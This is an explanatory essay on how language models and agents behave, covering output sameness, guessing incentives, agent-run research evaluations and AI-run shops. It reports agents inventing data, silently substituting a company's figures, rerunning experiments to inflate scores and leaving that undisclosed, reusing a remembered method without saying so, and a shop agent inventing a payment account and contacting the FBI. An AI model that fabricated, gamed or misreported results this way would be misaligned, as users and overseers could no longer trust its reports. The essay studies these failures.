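It is unclear whether the problem is getting worse. Patel, Crossman and colleagues compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026). In a test that asks for original uses for everyday objects, the average distance (one minus similarity) between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Parikh found no general trend after separating large models from small ones. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several recent Claude models became less so.

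### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this sameness to the people who rate models' answers. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Of two equally good jokes, a rater may prefer the one that sounds more like other jokes. Training on these ratings passes the preference on to the model.

The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. For a given request, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before this training, and let $q(y)$ be the answer's real quality. Suppose that the reward also rises with the logarithm of the answer's original probability:

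$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model, so it maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equals the same constant $\lambda$:

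$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta = \lambda$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ shows that it is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The biased part of the reward contributes a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_0(y)}$, which is the same as $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, and therefore

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out. The trained model then samples from its original distribution raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, which is above 1 whenever raters have any bias towards typical answers.

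Suppose that a model tells three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3, so each probability is cubed. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that two people who ask for a joke hear the same one rises from 38% to 64%. If rival companies start from models that favour similar answers because they were trained on similar text, the same effect also helps explain why their products give similar answers.

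*Verbalized Sampling* measured the bias using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, then tested whether the more probable answer was also rated more helpful. It tended to be, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1's base model (the model before any later training) and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5's.

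This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how strongly it affects a model. Two equally correct answers can differ in quality, and the more probable one may be clearer. The measurement also used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the power for answers of $T$ tokens is $1+\alpha/(\beta T)$. For example, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the power is 1.57 for a ten-token answer but 1.03 for one of 200 tokens.

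### Sameness before anyone rates the answers

The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before the developers had used any preference ratings, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar. Parikh found the same pattern in OLMo 3.1 32B, which gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after fine-tuning and 57% at the end of training. Part of the increase from 23% to 54% comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

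Fortier and colleagues then tested whether the fine-tuning examples create the favourites. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The model still preferred to call time a river, though no example had done so. In another version, they added one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The model still called time a river in 48% of its answers and did not learn the sandwich comparison. Teaching it that comparison took about five to seven copies of the example. But a single example could make an existing favourite much more common.

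The favourites therefore seem to come largely from pretraining. Parikh had base models choose among the most common answers across all the models, usually about six for each category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency does not explain the choice. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92% of the vegetables named were carrots.

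Typicality bias is therefore probably not the main cause in these open models, though it may still matter in models whose developers rely more heavily on human ratings. Later training can also reduce the repetition. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven.

### Asking for several answers

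Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for five answers and the probability of each. This brings variety because the most likely list of five jokes contains five different ones, whereas separate requests for one joke can each bring the same most likely joke. In their example, a model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee replied each time that the coffee had filed a police report because it got mugged. When asked once for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different jokes.

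The table shows how varied the answers were, averaged over several models. A score of 0 means all the answers had the same embedding.

| | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list, especially for jokes. Human judges also noticed more variety in the jokes, but they noticed little difference in poems and stories unless the request also asked for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method restores about two thirds of the base model's variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a less favourable result on simple questions with many valid answers. With 50 answers, GPT-4o reached 90% coverage when asked only for a list and 84% when it also had to give probabilities.

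Rewording the request helps less than it appears to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that called for originality, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The similarity scores fell and the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that such prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained similar. Consulting several models may therefore not be enough to get a range of ideas.

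### Copying people who knew more

The user of an agent usually wants one correct action, not a variety. Here imitation causes a different problem. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes it for any system that chooses its actions by predicting what comes next in records of behaviour. The people in those records often knew things that the records do not show. An engineer who has worked at a company for years can type the name of a database column without looking it up. The engineer's queries contain the name but not the experience behind it, so a model trained on them learns to type a column name without looking it up.

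Suppose that 70% of companies store the date on which a customer joined in a column called `created_at`, that the rest use `signup_date`, and that engineers always use the right name. An imitator that knows nothing about a particular company will write `created_at` 70% of the time, which is a reasonable first guess. But its input now contains a query that uses `created_at`, and in the records such queries came only from people who knew that the column existed. The correct probabilities are

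$$P(\texttt{created\_at}\text{ is right} \mid \text{an engineer chose it}) = 1$$

$$P(\texttt{created\_at}\text{ is right} \mid \text{the imitator chose it}) = 0.7$$

An imitator that treats its own query like any other query in the records uses the first probability when it should use the second. After guessing, it becomes certain of its guess and continues without checking, as a knowledgeable engineer would. *Shaking the foundations* calls this a delusion, in which the agent "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task".

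The remedy is to train the model to learn about the task only from the effects of its actions, such as an error message saying that the column does not exist. If a wrong value causes no error, the delusion remains. The problem also disappears if the records contain everything that the people in them knew. This is a theoretical result about pure imitation, so RL should weaken the problem in today's agents.

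### Grading that rewards guessing

RL can also make guessing worse, depending on how developers score the answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in a hard exam, who guess because a blank answer earns nothing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and none from admitting that it does not know. It should guess even if $p$ is 1%. If a wrong answer cost $c$ points, guessing would pay only when

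$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding separate tests for made-up answers would leave the main incentive to guess in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). An agent has the same incentive if honestly reporting missing data scores no better than inventing a figure.

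Newer evidence suggests that models still rarely say when they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study from November, models expressed no doubt in 75% of their wrong answers. When they answered questions that did not specify what they were about, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 answers.

### Stand-ins for missing data

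An agent's plausible guess can end up in a file that someone else relies on. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model made 30 attempts at each of ten routine office tasks, such as extracting lines from a text file, analysing spreadsheets and querying a database.

One task asked six questions about a database, sometimes about a company that was not in it. In some runs, DeepSeek V3.1 found that the company was missing, then chose another with a similar name and reported that company's figures instead. It often acknowledged the substitution in its reasoning, but anyone who saw only the figures would not have known about it.

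The weaker models invented data. After failing to get its code to run, Llama 4 Maverick assumed there were 100 customers with an average age of 35.5 and saved those numbers as its answer. In another run, it had to copy particular lines from a file and wrote "Line 5 content" in place of the fifth line. Granite sometimes created new database tables, filled them with made-up rows and answered from those.

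When asked about orders above an amount such as 24,734, Granite and Maverick also sometimes compared that number with the orders' ID numbers instead of their values. Roig suggests that this is because textbooks and tutorials usually use round sums of money, so an uneven number looks more like an ID.

Roig attributes the substituted companies to training that rewards helpfulness. Typicality, imitation and grading that rewards guessing could all have contributed, and the runs do not show which mattered most. DeepSeek V3.1's success rate on the database task rose from 53% to 88% when it was instructed to inspect the database first and to answer 0 if a company was missing. The original request gave no instructions for a missing company, so the failures were partly due to the task.

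All three models ran without extended reasoning and are well behind today's best, so these failures are probably less common now. DeepSeek V3.1 already scored 92% on the full set of tasks, compared with 59% for V3, its predecessor with the same architecture. Roig credits the gain mainly to reinforcement learning.

Agents can also choose the typical option when no information is missing. In an October 2025 podcast interview, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described an example from nanochat, his compact program for training a chatbot from scratch. He had written a custom routine for coordinating several graphics processors, but coding agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They also added error handling that the project did not need. This is one programmer's account of models that are now more than a year old, but the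 behavior resembles that of the robot arm that put a red block in a red bowl when it was told to mismatch the colors.

### When the typical answer is right

Most projects do use the standard component, so sharpening a model's preference for typical answers makes it more reliable on ordinary tasks, but less reliable on unusual ones. In the earlier example with three probabilities, cubing them raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 78% if only the first answer is correct, but lowers it from 30% to 17% if only the second is correct.

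Greater variety can also make answers worse. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers in Parikh's census, and 32% of its answers came from no other model. Of 22 of these unique answers sampled, 15 were valid, including "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the others did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful responses. Zhang and colleagues report that asking for probabilities did not reduce factual accuracy, but the simplest version of their method lowered the quality of creative writing, according to an AI judge. The loss was smaller in larger models.

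The value of variety therefore depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that people generally want it in creative writing and brainstorming, and it would presumably help an agent generate research ideas. An agent that needs the name of a database column gains nothing from five varied guesses, because it can look the name up. In Roig's study, Granite usually guessed the names first and completed 13 of 30 runs of one database task. When instructed to look at the database's structure first, it completed all 30.

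## Research projects carried out by agents

The answer to a research question often can't be looked up. A researcher has to propose a method or an explanation, design a test of it and decide whether to believe the result. In the summer and autumn of 2026, two groups tested whether agents could do this for AI research. The agents handled the technical work well but produced little of value. Yet that year, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and one model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

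### Two unpublished questions

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test projects whose success can't be measured by a number. Some developers had already tested such projects by submitting AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but these reviews are unreliable. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

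Kirgis and colleagues call their alternative a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the authors' answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. However, the reviewers know an AI wrote the work they are reviewing, and they may prefer their own approach.

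The first question came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. Language models often have fairly stable "personas", and the researchers asked whether one could measure and control a persona's traits by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second came from the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only when such a shift harmed accuracy.

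Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for calls to the model, a separate budget for graphics processors, and full web access. Each agent could also start subagents, one of which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it by the conference's criteria. Apart from granting the extension, the researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness and to ask for a more readable draft.

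The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and, in one case, repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system folder was missing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 ("strong reject"). They did like some things, including the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled the authors' own early ideas. The persona agent also had one unexpected result. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, but the agent found that training it only on the *style* of such answers did not.

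### What the logs showed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. One was poor judgment about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The persona agent, for example, picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", and trained models on small sets of text typical of each. It then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a model could score well by picking up the vocabulary even if its manner had not otherwise changed.

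The TabPFN agent tested its alarm mostly on artificial shifts it had created. On those, the alarm had an AUROC of 0.76, meaning that a harmful shift got a higher alarm score than a harmless one about 76% of the time. On real shifts, the AUROC fell to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers raised later, including the hand-picked traits. The agents responded unimaginatively, by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, said that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

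The AI reviews may have been hard to use because they listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones. According to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI reviewers pay too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with experts. The reviewer also saw only bad papers, so it is unclear whether it could recognise a good one. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

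Neither agent abandoned a failing project and started again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no detector of the kind requested could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", although he knew from experience that the signals the agent had tested do not work. The agent was therefore right about those signals, but it was wrong to generalise from a few failures. The instructions may have contributed to this mistake, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had not found an answer.

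Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The persona agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models have learned how long work takes from human writing, and do not account for an agent being able to reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

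*Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in a test where an agent has to discover a judge's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. Leading models improved when they could ask for more scores, but by default they did not use their full allowance. Claude Fable 5 did best with small allowances and gained nothing from the largest one.

Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. Compaction probably contributed, as it did for the agent that lost the notices about file ownership. The bug in OpenClaw also reset the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the persona run, and each reset lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and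 colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because the papers were about equally bad, but two runs on different questions are weak evidence either way.

### A second model and harness

To test whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. They used the "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. The harness reloaded the instructions on every turn. If the agent stopped early, it received a new review and had to continue.

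This agent spent its $3,000 too quickly, running out in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so its main experiments were too small and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no novel contribution. The agent did find and use a real dataset with a natural shift, a clear improvement on the Opus runs.

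The failures are therefore not limited to one model or harness, but the sample is tiny, with three full runs and two pilots on two questions. The pilots, which used Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, went even worse, so some of these problems may shrink as models improve. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a complex board game at which leading models did not improve over 30 attempts, even with a place to keep notes, but this example is already out of date. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games.

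The results are also hard to interpret. Some members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this view as a possible bias. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into an early belief.

### Reinventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI set a narrower task that was scored. Agents had to invent a way of training language models that was as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The method they had to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced in January 2026.

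In ordinary RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a model that writes a faulty program learns only that the whole attempt failed. SDPO also uses the feedback, such as an error message. The model writes an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ and receives feedback $f$. The same model then acts as its own teacher. With the feedback added to its input, it works out how probable it now finds each token of the original attempt. The useful quantity for the token at position $t$ is

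$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. Suppose the program crashed because it asked for the tenth item in a list of nine. Before seeing the error, the model gave the token "10" a probability of 0.6, and afterwards it gives it 0.1. The difference is about −1.8, so training makes that token less likely in future, while tokens that had nothing to do with the crash barely change. The model does not have to write a second attempt, which keeps the method cheap.

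GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Each score is the agent's improvement over a strong existing method, as a percentage of SDPO's improvement, so 0% means no improvement and 100% means matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol scored 35%. But its method slowed training considerably, and its score fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains made outside the rules. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

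Both models also raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from luck. If a method has no effect and chance alone moves its score by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. The models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

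The write-ups described the methods at length, even though the methods did little, and they barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. A reader would have had to examine the experiments to learn that the contribution was small, not new, or both. Kirgis and colleagues saw much less of this. Their subagents misreported or made up results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

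GPT-6 Astra later achieved the highest score on Epoch's task, but it had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method from a partial reconstruction of the paper's, without disclosing this. Its score is therefore poor evidence that it can invent a method. Fable 5.1 also seemed to know the paper and tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text, so coming up with the idea was evidently only part of the difficulty.

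Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found that its agents struggled to come up with ideas, perhaps because they concentrated on other people's published solutions. When the company tried again without internet access, models including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still produced no fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best resembled ones already in the literature. Human raters' typicality bias could contribute to this, as could the fact that familiar ingredients often work. The models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results.

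Epoch's comparison is also demanding, because SDPO is a success that researchers chose to publish, and the score doesn't include their failed ideas. Epoch has tried only this one innovation so far, and it has no results from human experts with the same computing budget and no internet. Some experts might also have achieved very little under those conditions.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

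A model's research ideas can look better on paper than they turn out to be. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers scored both the written ideas and the finished projects. The table shows the average change in score from idea to finished project on a ten-point scale, using figures from *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

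| Change in score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The effectiveness score of the AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while that of the human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78. The final difference was not statistically significant when compared idea by idea, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse than the human ones.

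People did the experiments in both groups, so an agent's poor execution cannot explain the fall. Reviewers have to guess whether an idea will work until the project is finished and they can see the results. The system's selection method may have made the fall larger. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament judged by a model, which would tend to favour ideas that look good before they are tested.

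The ideas came from a 2024 model, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. The shadow evaluations are the closest comparison, and they point to a different weakness. Experts liked the agents' initial hypotheses, but problems began when the agents had to test them.

### Where AI does better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose and interpret experiments. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then plans the next one. Because the coding agent is always Opus 4.8, a better score should reflect better choices rather than better programming.

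The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. Some of the 24 human experts had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts had the same limit and the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

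Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where $s$ is the lower of the two final scores and $C(s)$ is the computing time needed to reach it. The run with the lower final score counts as having needed its whole budget. If the expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, it is 10/40, or 0.25. The multipliers are combined with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average out to 1.

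Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore improved recently mostly in how quickly they reach a good result.

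Agents do sometimes come up with new ideas on tasks like these. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable added new ideas to the leading solution. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, so they started from an older solution and improved it mostly by shortening its training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

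Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can do something new. GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 15% in Epoch's test, had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. It concerns networks of points and connecting lines that stay in one piece when any single line is removed. The conjecture is that every such network, however large, has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. For example, when four points are all joined to one another, the four triangles together use each of the six lines twice. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for about half a century, so a successful proof must contain something they had missed.

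### Novelty, checking and judgment

AI systems have found proofs that nobody had found before, and the agents in the shadow evaluations began with hypotheses that experts respected but ran into difficulties later. Novelty alone therefore cannot explain why agents succeed at some tasks and fail at others.

How easily results can be checked explains more. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and so can a program if the proof is in a suitable formal language. In TasteVal, the Researcher receives a score after each experiment, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback. Anthropic chose similarly convenient conditions when it had agents look for ways to train a stronger model using a weaker one. Both models were small enough that each training run took less than two hours. Kirgis and colleagues count this experiment among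 the cases where agents have outperformed human experts.

But Epoch's task also had a score, and the agents did badly. Part of the reason may be that the score was noisy enough for a useless method to look good after several runs, whereas a wrong proof stays wrong however many times it is submitted.

People chose the main research question every time, so the need to choose one cannot explain any of these results. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste to include choosing problems, but TasteVal does not measure that skill. How well agents choose their own questions is largely untested.

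The ability to judge one's own evidence fits the results better. The TabPFN agent could calculate a score for its alarm at any time, but it had chosen the shifts used to calculate it, so a high score could mean either that the alarm was good or that the shifts were easy to detect. The persona agent had the same problem with its word lists. In TasteVal, somebody else had chosen the test data and written the scoring program, so the Researcher had to interpret its results but did not have to decide what counted as success.

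Opus 5.5 is newer than the Opus 4.8 used in the shadow evaluations, which complicates this explanation. A better test would give the same model the same project twice, once with a fixed collection of real datasets and a scoring program, and once without them. If judging evidence is the main obstacle, the model should do much better with the datasets and scoring program.

Newer models still fall short on broader research work, though by less. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November follow-up by Hong (2026), reports that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

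If agents remain much better at the checkable parts of research, the other parts will limit how much they speed up the whole. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by the team behind the shadow evaluations, makes this point using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents do a fraction $p$ of the work $k$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

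$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If agents do half the work a hundred times as fast, the overall speedup is 1.98, so the project still takes slightly more than half as long as before. If they could do 95% of the work at that speed, the project would go about 17 times as fast. Nobody has a good estimate of $p$ for AI research, and it may rise if researchers find ways to turn open-ended questions into ones whose answers can be scored reliably.

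## Running a shop and doing everyday errands

Running a vending machine requires no new ideas. The owner orders drinks, fills the slots, sets prices and pays the bills, and models' training data covers all of this extensively. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses this business because each step is easy but keeping it up for months is hard. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The company later worked with Anthropic on a real shop, where the agent lost money and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic suspects that the agent kept behaving like a helpful assistant when the job needed a merchant. This explains the discounts fairly well, but not all of the shop's other failures, and several newer models have gone wrong in the opposite direction.

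### A delivery that came later in the day

In the simulation, the main agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep its vending machine. It searches the web for wholesalers and orders from them by email, and another model writes the wholesalers' replies. A second agent stands in for the person who fills the machine, changes its prices and collects the cash. Daily sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the range of products. If a drink has a price elasticity of −2, for example, raising its price by 10% cuts sales by about 20%. The main agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the main agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

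The score is the agent's final cash plus the cost of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, though it sold nothing in the shortest one. The one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. In its best run, Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the person had missed.

That run went wrong when Sonnet tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. The supplier's email gave an expected date, and that morning Sonnet told its helper to stock the goods. They had not arrived, so the helper reported errors. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, Sonnet wrote to an executive team that did not exist, announced that the business was closing, and then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to carry on, it replied that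 the business was dead. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Other models misread deliveries in the same way but reacted differently. One o3-mini run spent about 1,300 messages typing tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived, and sent the supplier daily legal threats, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash reread an old email, noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to restock, and started selling again. Mostly, though, the agents kept acting on their first mistake, as agents often do in longer runs.

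Backlund and Petersson argue that poor memory does not explain these failures. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day a model's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling. But this figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days on average but took 111 to fill its memory. Without it, the correlation in their data is 0.81. Nine averages are too few to settle the question. In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o mini was given a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens and did worse with more, so a shortage of memory was not the main problem for that small model, at least.

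### Discounts for anyone who asked

The real shop, a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment, opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. Claudius could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

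Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for a brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch specialities. It also refused requests for dangerous items. But employees talked it into many discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. One employee had first ordered the cubes as a joke. Claudius then bought a lot of them, quoted prices without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

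Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. An assistant usually succeeds by pleasing the person writing to it. When the model runs a shop, that person is the other party to a deal, and the owner whose money is at stake is not in the conversation.

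Some of the failures don't fit this explanation. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, which looks more like the way other agents make up plausible data when the real data is missing. Its return to offering discount codes could be due to poor memory as much as to excessive kindness.

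Helpfulness doesn't explain the strangest episode either. On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after wrongly deciding that somebody had modified it as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

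### What changed when the shop did

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, says the shop did much better. Few weeks now ended in a loss, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had replaced the model with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewritten the instructions, and added a customer database, a web browser and a tool for setting reminders. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped.

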